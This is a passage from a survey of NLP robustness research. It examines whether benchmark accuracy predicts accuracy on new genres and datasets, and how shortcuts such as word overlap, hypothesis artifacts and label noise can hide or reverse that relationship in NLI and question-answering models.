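The proof assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned, and a shortcut can violate this. Suppose the input has one real feature and one shortcut, such as word overlap. In the training genres both equal the label plus standard normal noise. In the new genre the real feature stays the same, but the shortcut now equals the opposite of the label plus noise. A model that gives the real feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of s has

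Φ⁻¹(A) = (1 + s)/√(1 + s²) in-domain, and
Φ⁻¹(A′) = (1 − s)/√(1 + s²) in the new genre.

| Weight on the shortcut | In-domain accuracy | Accuracy on the new genre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.25 | 88.7 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 50.0 |

Models that rely more on the shortcut are more accurate in-domain and less accurate on the new genre, so the two accuracies are negatively correlated across these models. The model with the highest benchmark accuracy does no better than chance on the new genre.

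Even if the shortcut becomes pure noise in the new genre instead of reversing, accuracy there still falls from 84.1 to 76.0 per cent as the shortcut's weight rises from 0 to 1. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) conclude more generally, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that a strong positive trend disappears when a non-causal feature's link to the label reverses or becomes weak enough.

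However, the trend is negative only because these models differ in how much they use the shortcut. If they all gave it a weight of 0.5 but differed in how accurately they read both features, the new-genre probit would be (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3 of the in-domain probit for every model, and the trend would be a straight line with a positive slope. A model with twice as much noise as the one in the table would do worse on both, scoring 74.9 per cent in-domain and 58.8 per cent on the new genre. Ranking these models by in-domain accuracy would also rank them correctly on the new genre, even though the shortcut lowers all their scores there.

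### Effective robustness

A model that does better on new text than its in-domain accuracy predicts has effective robustness. If T is the trend fitted to ordinary models, the effective robustness of a model f is

A′(f) − T(A(f)), where T(A) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(A) + offset).

When a/g is 0.8, the trend predicts 84.7 per cent on the new genre for a model that scores 90 in-domain. If that model scores 88 on the new genre, its effective robustness is 3.3 points and its gap is 2 points. The gap alone is a poor way to compare models, because a model that scores 60 in-domain and 58 on the new genre also has a gap of 2 points but lies exactly on the trend, so its effective robustness is zero.

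Effective robustness can also be misleading. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the trend. If the model that scores 90 in-domain and 84.7 on the new genre guesses on half the items, its scores fall to 70.0 and 67.4. The trend predicts 66.3 on the new genre for a model that scores 70 in-domain, so guessing adds about 1 point of effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the new genre by about 17 points.

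Pretraining sometimes creates effective robustness. In the image experiments, pretrained models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on wildlife images followed a different line. Miller, Taori and colleagues suggest that the varied pretraining images contained camera angles missing from the wildlife training data, but they did not test this.

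### The line in language tasks

The largest study of this kind on text is *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022). It covers more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and 16 reading comprehension datasets. SQuAD was the in-domain dataset. The other 15 were the four SQuAD test sets that Miller, Krauth and colleagues built and 11 datasets from MRQA 2019.

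The researchers plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on the other 15 datasets, with logit scales on both axes. Almost all models did worse on the new datasets. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD to mark the answer in the passage followed a single, approximately linear trend, whichever of the three main network designs they used. Among the BERT and GPT-2 models compared, size had no strong relation to effective robustness, which is how far a model performs above the trend. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to make models more robust, did not move models off the trend.

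This agrees with the correlation of 0.99 in MRQA 2019, where the systems were far fewer and more alike. For models trained in the same way on SQuAD, the SQuAD score therefore predicted average performance on other datasets well, although that performance was lower than on SQuAD.

Models that had not been trained on SQuAD tended to do better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. Some of them answered without any examples (zero-shot inference), while others were given a few solved examples in their input, with no change to their parameters (in-context learning). The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

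SQuAD is not really in-domain for a zero-shot model, because the model's developers have not fitted it to SQuAD's passages or to the way SQuAD's annotators mark answers. The model's effective robustness may therefore mean only that it lacks the advantage fine-tuned models have on SQuAD. Consistent with this explanation, effective robustness fell when Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune certain GPT models from 16 to 1,024.

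A model fine-tuned on a dataset may score only slightly higher on it than the same model fine-tuned on a different dataset. In the 2025 experiment by Stacey and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored only about 1 point higher on SNLI after training on SNLI than after training on MultiNLI.

Two other benchmarks extend the comparison beyond reading comprehension. *GLUE-X* (2022) takes its training data from GLUE, and *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) counts 8 training datasets and 16 for evaluation. They cover tasks such as NLI, judging sentiment and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. This design lets researchers check whether models keep their ranking on several tasks, but changing the dataset can again change the labelling conventions as well as the text.

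BOSS (Yuan et al., 2023) has 20 datasets for five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference (NLI), named entity recognition and reading comprehension. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each task as having one large in-domain dataset and three others. The in-domain datasets include Amazon reviews for sentiment analysis, MultiNLI for NLI and SQuAD for reading comprehension.

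*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that the BOSS experiments found positive correlations between in-domain performance and robustness on the other datasets. This is a weaker result than a linear relationship because it supports choosing the model with the higher benchmark score but doesn't provide an estimate of that model's accuracy on new text.

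### Differences between new datasets

A trend based on the average of 15 datasets can hide large differences between them. It also doesn't show whether effective robustness is a consistent property of a model, so that a model that does better than expected on one new dataset will also do better than expected on another.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models for natural language inference (NLI) on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI. The models came from two families, OPT (2022) and OLMo2 (2024). At several points during fine-tuning, they tested each model on the dataset it was being trained on and on seven others.

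For each new dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts the model's accuracy from its in-domain accuracy at the same moment. The residual at time t on dataset j is

eⱼ(t) = actual accuracy on j − accuracy predicted from in-domain accuracy.

They then correlated the residuals on one new dataset with those on another. This partial correlation leaves out whatever the two datasets share through in-domain accuracy. If effective robustness were a general property, these correlations should be consistently positive.

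The partial correlation between the same two datasets could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another. This variation followed no clear pattern by model size, model family or training dataset.

The result shows that a better-than-expected score on one new dataset is weak evidence that a model will also do better than expected on another. It does not show that in-domain accuracy fails to predict accuracy on new text, since the method removes that relation before making the comparison. Part of the inconsistency may be noise. Successive versions of a model during training are very similar, so two sets of residuals can be positively or negatively correlated by chance.

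The table compares the seven models by their published average accuracies after training on 128 MultiNLI examples. These tests have only two labels, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The last column is the correlation, across the seven models, between accuracy on MultiNLI and accuracy on that row's dataset.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | Correlation with MultiNLI |
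|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (in-domain) | 89.0 | 87.4 | – |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 | 0.97 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 | 0.95 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 | 0.55 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 | 0.27 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 | 0.13 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 | −0.15 |

MultiNLI accuracy predicted accuracy on SNLI and RTE well but barely predicted it on WNLI and PAWS. HANS, which tests for one particular shortcut, was in between, with a correlation of 0.75. Neither of the two large models, OPT and OLMo2, is more robust in general. Their in-domain scores are similar, but OPT is 21 points better on SciTail and OLMo2 is 18 points better on PAWS.

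Seven models from two families are too few for precise correlations, and most of the OPT scores on the last three datasets are close to chance, leaving little variation to predict. These datasets also differ from MultiNLI in more than genre. ANLI was built from items that fooled earlier models, and PAWS from sentence pairs that share most of their words.

Residuals can agree when the new datasets resemble each other. In the dependency track of SANCL 2012, newspaper scores correlated at 0.90 with average web scores, and scores on Yahoo! Answers correlated at 0.99 with scores on business reviews. If both web genres correlated with the newspaper at 0.90, their partial correlation would be

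(0.99 − 0.90²)/(1 − 0.90²) = 0.95.

A parser that did better than expected on one kind of web text therefore usually did so on the other. This comparison covers twelve finished systems, while Boglioni and colleagues compared stages of training within one model, so the two results are compatible. A test on text similar to the target genre can add a lot of information to a benchmark score, even if a test on an unrelated dataset adds little.

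### Pooled test items

The linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy may also fail for subsets of a single test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches existing test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse. Most of its datasets contain images, but one, CivilComments, contains online comments that models classify as toxic or not. The out-of-domain comments differ from the training data in which groups of people they mention, such as religious or ethnic groups.

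They trained 710 language models for this task, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Their method, OODSelect, gives each comment j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(A, Aₛ) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)².

Here A stands for the models' in-domain accuracies and Aₛ for their accuracies on the weighted comments, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the size of the selection close to a chosen number S. They used 60 per cent of the models to select the comments, 20 per cent to choose between selections and the last 20 per cent to measure the correlation.

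| Out-of-domain comments | Correlation with in-domain accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 52,823 | 0.98 |
| 25,000 chosen at random | 0.98 |
| 25,000 that models most often misclassified | 0.98 |
| 25,000 chosen by OODSelect | −0.96 |

The relation therefore reverses on almost half of the comments, even though the full set shows one of the strongest correlations measured on text. Comparing only the models' ranks, which reduces the influence of outliers, gives a less extreme correlation of −0.73 on the selected comments.

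An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose model A is better than model B in-domain. On half of the new comments, A scores 90 per cent and B scores 80. On the other half, A scores 68 and B scores 74. A is ahead overall, by 79 to 77, but a user whose text resembles the second half would do better with B.

OODSelect searches for exactly such a half, so finding one is less surprising than if someone had picked the comments for another reason. Testing on separate models shows that the reversal is not an accident of the models used for the search. But both steps use the same comments, and some of these may have wrong labels. A better model is more likely to give the right answer on a mislabeled comment and be marked wrong.

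Salaudeen and Zhang's team argue against such explanations by pointing out that the most misclassified items do not show the same reversal. In CivilComments, however, the correlation for the 5,000 hardest comments is exactly zero, probably because no model got any of them right. This result is not evidence about labels that only some models contradict. For the 7,500 hardest comments and larger subsets, the correlation is at least 0.95, which is better evidence that difficulty alone does not cause the reversal.

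Without knowing what kind of text reverses the ranking, nobody can tell in advance whether a new collection of comments will resemble the half that follows the line or the half that reverses it. For chest X-rays, medical records gave a partial answer. One condition affecting the lining of the lungs was recorded for 68 per cent of a selected subset, compared with 61 per cent of the full set. For other datasets, AI models were used to describe the selected photographs, but the results were inconsistent.

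### Benchmarks without harmful shortcuts

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection. Researchers often use out-of-domain benchmarks to test whether models depend on shortcuts, but a benchmark can reveal this only if the shortcut stops working in the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes such dependence and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts.

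Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert as treatment. If patients at another hospital also have tubes in their X-rays, the model does well there too, and the test appears successful. But the model fails on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

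MultiNLI could have the same weakness. The same workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, so a model that relies on patterns in their writing could do well in every genre.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues studied mainly image datasets. They also applied their framework to CivilComments and, according to Stanford HAI, found that shortcuts are a concern for text too. They recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and avoid averaging over datasets.

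A line does not prove that a shift is harmless, though. In the calculation with two features, models that all relied equally on a reversed shortcut still formed a rising line. Whether a trend reveals the shortcut depends on which models are included as well as on the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note that Teney and colleagues (2023) found relations other than a strong positive one in some real datasets once they included a more varied set of models.

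### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with images and simulated data, not text. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. They changed some of the training labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained every network until it reproduced all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and then tested it on digits whose colour was less informative. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but the correlation became negative as the noise increased.

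They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had created a shortcut linking region to label. With a label-noise probability of 0.5, networks that had memorised the whole training set showed a negative trend. The trend was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and training stopped before the networks had memorised them. Further experiments suggested that the shortcut was also necessary, so the reversal required wrong labels, a shortcut and complete memorisation together.

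To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of that example. In-domain, these details do little harm because they mostly cancel out, but a shift that pushes many of them in the same direction can overwhelm the real signal. Sanyal and colleagues proved for linear models that, under certain conditions, the probability of an error after the shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses. When some labels were wrong in their simulations, more training data improved in-domain accuracy but lowered out-of-domain accuracy, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise.

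NLI data contain disagreements of this kind, but probably far fewer. In MultiNLI, individual annotators agreed with the official label 87 to 90 per cent of the time, so perhaps one in ten labels would be open to dispute if a single person had chosen each one, as in the training set. These disputes also tend to concern ambiguous sentences rather than occur at random. An experiment that varied the label noise in NLI training data and tested many models on new genres would show whether the reversal can occur in NLI.

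### Common shifts

The strongest claims about accuracy on the line go beyond what Miller, Taori and colleagues originally proposed. They state that not all shifts produce a linear trend, and they limit their formal conjecture to particular pairs of datasets and to models trained in the standard way on the in-domain data. For those pairs, they conjecture that the fitted line predicts every such model's accuracy on the new data to within 1 percentage point.

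The line has considerable support as a description of common shifts. Sanyal and colleagues, who showed how to reverse it, cite two earlier studies that found it in most datasets and settings. Qiao and Low (2024) proved in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that label noise makes models rely more on shortcuts. But on real benchmarks, methods that resist label noise did not necessarily outperform ordinary training, and Qiao and Low suspect that this kind of failure is less pronounced in practice than in theory.

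Even the finding that most benchmarks are unsuitable for testing shortcuts partly supports the linear trend, because it means the trend appeared in most of the datasets examined. The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark is for. A developer checking whether a model depends on chest tubes needs a test in which the tubes are missing, while a user choosing a model for ordinary customer letters needs a test that resembles those letters, including any shortcuts that happen to work in them.

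Nobody knows how common harmful shifts are outside benchmarks. Existing counts cover datasets that researchers chose to build, which are not a random sample of the texts people apply models to. The evidence is also narrower for text than for images. The large text studies cover reading comprehension and toxic comments, and most of their models are from 2022 or earlier.

Miller, Taori and colleagues suggest that someone who finds the line for one shift can reasonably expect it for similar shifts. A trend measured on Reddit posts is some evidence about posts on another forum, but much weaker evidence about legal contracts. A user can also check the trend by testing several models of different strength on a sample of the new text. With 500 labelled items and an accuracy near 85 per cent, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. A sample of that size is large enough to show whether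 models 20 points apart on the benchmark keep their order, but too small to rank models 1 point apart.

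## Tests for shortcuts that new genres do not expose

Nangia and colleagues, who organised RepEval, thought that the systems had learned general representations, partly because the systems' scores were equal on seen and unseen genres. The organisers also tagged 1,000 development pairs for 13 features, such as negation and long sentences, and found that accuracy was fairly even across the tags. They took this as a sign that no system relied on a "particular narrow feature" of the data. If they were right, the equal scores could not have come from a shortcut that worked in all ten genres.

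### Accuracy by linguistic feature

Three teams submitted the pair-by-pair answers that this analysis needed. The published figures for two of them, TALP-UPC and Rivercorners, are identical in all 26 rows, although their overall scores differ by about 4 points. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the table covers only the baseline and alpha's single network. It shows percentage accuracy for seven of the 13 features. The numbers of pairs are based on the assumption that half of the sample came from seen genres.

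| Feature | Pairs from seen genres | Baseline, seen | alpha, seen | Baseline, unseen | alpha, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 130 | 71 | 75 | 69 | 72 |
| Quantifier, such as "some" | 125 | 64 | 74 | 70 | 77 |
| Long sentence | 100 | 50 | 67 | 55 | 67 |
| High word overlap | 30 | 50 | 63 | 58 | 76 |
| Conditional | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Antonyms | 15 | 67 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Quantities or times | 15 | 50 | 33 | 46 | 46 |

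Many of these figures are too uncertain to use. With 15 pairs, an accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 25 points. Nangia and colleagues therefore limited their claim to the more common tags, but accuracy varied more across those tags than they suggest. The baseline got only 50 per cent of the long-sentence pairs right, 17 points below its overall score. There are about 100 such pairs, so the difference is too large to be chance.

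The baseline also scored 50 per cent on pairs that share more than 70 per cent of their words. With about 30 such pairs, a score this low could just about be chance. But these are the pairs that would mislead a system that equates shared words with entailment, so the table already contained a hint of a shortcut.

A tag also mixes pairs on which a shortcut works with pairs on which it fails. Suppose a system answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation, and three quarters of the pairs with negation are contradictions. The system would score 75 per cent on that tag, as alpha did, without comparing the two sentences. To detect the shortcut, researchers have to look separately at the pairs on which it fails.

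### Stress tests of the RepEval systems

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues built such pairs in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) and tested the RepEval systems on them. They first examined 100 mistakes that UNC's system made on seen genres and attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to negation. The system tended to answer "entailment" when the sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared very few.

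They then edited every development pair in ways that don't change the correct label. In one test they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also occur in the premise. In another they added "and false is not true", which also adds a negation. The table gives percentage accuracy on seen and unseen genres.

| System | Original, seen | Original, unseen | "True is true", seen | "True is true", unseen | "False is not true", seen | "False is not true", unseen |
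|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 74.2 | 74.8 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| alpha | 73.7 | 72.8 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 52.4 | 52.2 |
| Rivercorners | 71.3 | 71.6 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 49.5 | 50.4 |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2 | 70.8 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 51.4 | 51.9 |

When the first phrase was added, UNC's system lost 27 points on seen genres and fell from the best of the four to the worst. Yet its scores on seen and unseen genres stayed within 0.5 points of each other in both tests, so even a weakness this large did not show up in the gap that RepEval measured.

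People don't normally end a sentence with "and true is true", so part of the loss may come from the strangeness of the text. Annotators still labelled these pairs well, agreeing with the official labels 91 per cent of the time. The second phrase is about as strange as the first, but it lowered the four systems' accuracy on seen genres by a further 4 to 8 points. That extra loss is better evidence that the systems treated "not" as a sign of contradiction.

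A third test replaced one word with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The correct label is contradiction, although the two sentences share nearly all their words. On the seen genres, UNC scored 15 per cent and alpha scored 12 per cent, far below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The automatic replacement did not always produce a contradiction, but at least two of three annotators accepted the label for 86 per cent of a sample, so wrong labels explain little of the low scores.

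### Why the same shortcut can work in every genre

A short calculation shows how a model can depend heavily on a shortcut and still have no gap. Let q be the share of test pairs on which the shortcut points to the right label. If the model's accuracy is a on those pairs and b on the rest, its overall accuracy is

A = qa + (1 − q)b.

Now suppose that the shortcut works on a share q′ of the pairs from unseen genres, and that a and b stay the same. The gap is then

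A − A′ = (q − q′)(a − b).

The difference a − b measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the shortcut. If the shortcut works equally often in both groups of genres, the accuracy gap between them is zero, however large a − b is. The shortcut is likely to work equally often in both groups in MultiNLI, because the same workers wrote all the hypotheses under largely the same instructions.

Two teams measured q for shortcuts in the hypothesis by training classifiers without the premise. Nobody can infer the label from the hypothesis alone, so any accuracy above the most common label's share, about 35 per cent, must come from patterns in how the workers wrote.

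| Classifier that sees only the hypothesis | Seen genres | Unseen genres |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| BiLSTM | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Most common label | 35.4 | 35.2 |

The first row comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) and the second from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). Both classifiers are almost as accurate on unseen genres as on seen ones. On SNLI, where all the premises are captions, they reach 67 and 69 per cent. Poliak and colleagues suggest that using several genres may have reduced the bias in MultiNLI, but they doubt that adding more would remove it.

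Workers often contradicted a premise with words like "no" and "never". Neutral hypotheses often contain "because" or "popular", since inventing a reason or quality is an easy way to add something the premise leaves open. For entailment, workers often replaced a detail with a vaguer word, such as "some" or "various". Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most revealing words are fairly rare, so the classifier must combine many small clues.

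They then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which were the rest. They tested three full models, all of which would have been ineligible for RepEval because they compare the two sentences word by word.

| Model | Easy, seen | Hard, seen | Easy, unseen | Hard, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 85.3 | 55.8 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
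| ESIM | 86.2 | 59.3 | 85.2 | 58.9 |
| DIIN | 87.6 | 64.1 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

On seen genres, ESIM scores 27 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones. But the share of easy pairs differs by only 1.6 points between seen and unseen genres, so by the formula above this shortcut adds 0.4 points to the gap.

The shortcut may not account for all of the 27 points, because the hard pairs could be difficult for other reasons, such as doubtful labels. The models must also be using the premise, since a model that repeated fastText's answers would get every hard pair wrong.

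Results on the hard pairs also partly support the RepEval organisers. For each of the three models, scores on hard pairs from seen and unseen genres are within half a point of each other. If clues in the hypothesis had been hiding a loss on new genres, the loss should have appeared on these pairs, where the clues are misleading. The models could still be using other shortcuts on these pairs, which depend on how the two sentences match.

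### Word overlap and word order

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested three shortcuts of this second kind with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs they generated from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong one in the rest.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
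| Lexical overlap | A sentence entails anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A sentence entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A sentence entails every complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50 per cent. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and counted predictions of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment. The last three columns give accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut fails.

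| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On the pairs where the shortcuts work, all four models scored at least 93 per cent. They answered "entailment" almost every time, regardless of word order. BERT's average over all of HANS is about 55 per cent, close to chance, because it scored nearly perfectly on the half where the shortcuts work and very low on the other half.

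The MultiNLI training data does little to discourage models from predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Among the training pairs with this overlap, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care", so a model can label them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

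Such pairs are too rare in the benchmark to affect accuracy much. At a rate of 261 in 392,702, a test set of 10,000 would contain about seven, and a model could get all seven wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points. An unseen genre would reveal the shortcut only if such pairs were much more common in it. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that they are rare in any NLI dataset written by crowdworkers, whatever the genre, but did not count them by genre.

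They also retrained BERT on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. Its accuracy on HANS rose to 100 per cent in every category, while its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4. MultiNLI scores therefore hardly differ between a model that almost always uses the shortcuts on these templates and one that never does.

However, BERT may have partly memorised the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training data, the retrained model did well on some of them and got others completely wrong. On comparisons from another dataset, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

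### One hundred versions of BERT

Two models with the same benchmark score can also differ greatly by chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The versions started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting values of the small classifier on top. The table gives percentage accuracy.

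| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, seen genres | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, lexical overlap fails | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| HANS, subsequence fails | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent fails | 3 | 24 | 13 |

On MultiNLI, two versions gave the same answer on an average of 93 per cent of pairs. But on HANS pairs where lexical overlap points to the wrong answer, their accuracy varied by 50 points. The range was wider for the simplest pairs, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the worst version got none right and the best got 66 per cent.

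The differences seem to reflect distinct solutions to the task. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compares the versions that did best and worst on the lexical overlap pairs, five of each, by blending the parameters of two at a time in varying proportions and testing each blend. Blends of two versions that rely on the shortcut worked well, but blends of one of these with a version that generalises tended to do much worse.

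Benchmark scores would therefore barely help a developer choose which of these 100 versions handles word order best. McCoy and colleagues did not test the versions on unseen genres, but if sentence pairs like those in HANS are equally rare there, a mismatched test would not distinguish the versions either.

Benchmark scores are more useful for comparing models that clearly differ in strength. BERT had the highest MultiNLI score of the four models tested on HANS and did best on two of the three shortcuts. The seven models that Boglioni and colleagues compared showed the same tendency.

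### Shortcuts shared between question answering datasets

Changing the whole dataset should be more likely to break a shortcut than changing only the genre of the premises. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues checked whether it does for reading comprehension in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025). They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, by their accuracy on five other datasets.

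They then ranked the same models by how much they relied on five known shortcuts. One is to pick an answer close to words from the question. Another is to pick whichever name of the right type appears first, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "Who". For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it cannot, and measured how much lower each model's accuracy was on the second group.

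They compared two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A high value here means that the models that did best on a dataset also tended to rely least on shortcuts. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained one network, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn and measured its average reliance on shortcuts.

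| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Loss of accuracy without shortcuts, after training on this dataset (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

The ordinary SQuAD score predicted which models rely less on shortcuts far better than scores on SearchQA or Natural Questions did. With only ten models, unrelated rankings could give a τ of up to about 0.5 by chance, so the order of the top four datasets means little. The paper gives slightly different values in two places for TriviaQA (0.81 and 0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.76 and 0.78).

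Taking text from a new source does not seem to make a dataset better at revealing shortcuts. Natural Questions, which uses Wikipedia passages like SQuAD, was the worst at this, but SearchQA, which uses web search results, was almost as bad. Štefánik and colleagues suspect the format is the cause, since passages in both datasets contain unusual markers. These markers could confuse a model and lower its score regardless of how much it relies on shortcuts.

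The last column helps explain why an out-of-domain test can fail to expose a shortcut. Models trained on any of the other five datasets also relied on some of SQuAD's shortcuts, and the loss was about five times as large after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD. A model can use a shortcut that works in both the training and test datasets to do well on both. However, some of the larger losses may occur because questions that the shortcuts cannot solve are harder, especially for a model that has never trained on SQuAD.

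Choosing by the wrong dataset made only a modest difference for these models. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, and lost an average of 4.7 per cent of its accuracy where shortcuts failed. The model that relied least on shortcuts, a version of ELECTRA-Large, lost 3.6 per cent. These losses are much smaller than those on HANS, partly because the questions came from SQuAD and were not designed to make models fail.

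### How much rare failures matter

One objection to tests like HANS is that we learn little from them about ordinary use. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, point out that such challenge sets may not reflect typical shifts like a change of genre. HANS consists of sentences about doctors, actors and lawyers that a program assembled from templates, and few users need a model to judge sentences like these.

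HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. After McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of their crowdworkers for failing simple control questions, the rest scored 76 per cent on HANS, compared with 92 per cent for crowdworkers on MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent on HANS. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75 and 77 per cent), so their mistakes did not come from the shortcuts.

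How much the weakness lowers a user's accuracy depends on how often the shortcut fails in that user's text. BERT scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI and 16 per cent on HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, a difference of 68 points. If 1 per cent of a user's pairs were of that kind, BERT's overall accuracy would fall by about 0.7 points, and if 10 per cent were, by almost 7.

Such pairs are rare in MultiNLI because crowdworkers usually bring in new words when they write false or uncertain statements. This is weak evidence that the pairs are rare elsewhere. The mix is different when someone uses an NLI model to check whether a summary follows from a report, because a faulty summary may reuse the report's words but get wrong who did what to whom.

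So the reply is a sound objection to using a HANS score to predict accuracy on a new genre. But equal scores still do not show that a model has learned general representations of sentence meaning. A model that ignores word order has not learned them, even if the mistake seldom affects its score.

### Later models on the same tests

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, all far stronger than the RepEval systems. Models trained on MultiNLI generalised well to its unseen genres and to SNLI, but did poorly on DNLI, an NLI dataset built from dialogue. The table shows the best accuracy on several challenge sets among NLI models that scored at least 85 per cent in-domain.

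| Challenge set | Best accuracy | In-domain score minus this accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI hard pairs, seen genres | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| MultiNLI hard pairs, unseen genres | 88.2 | 3.3 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6 | 42.5 |

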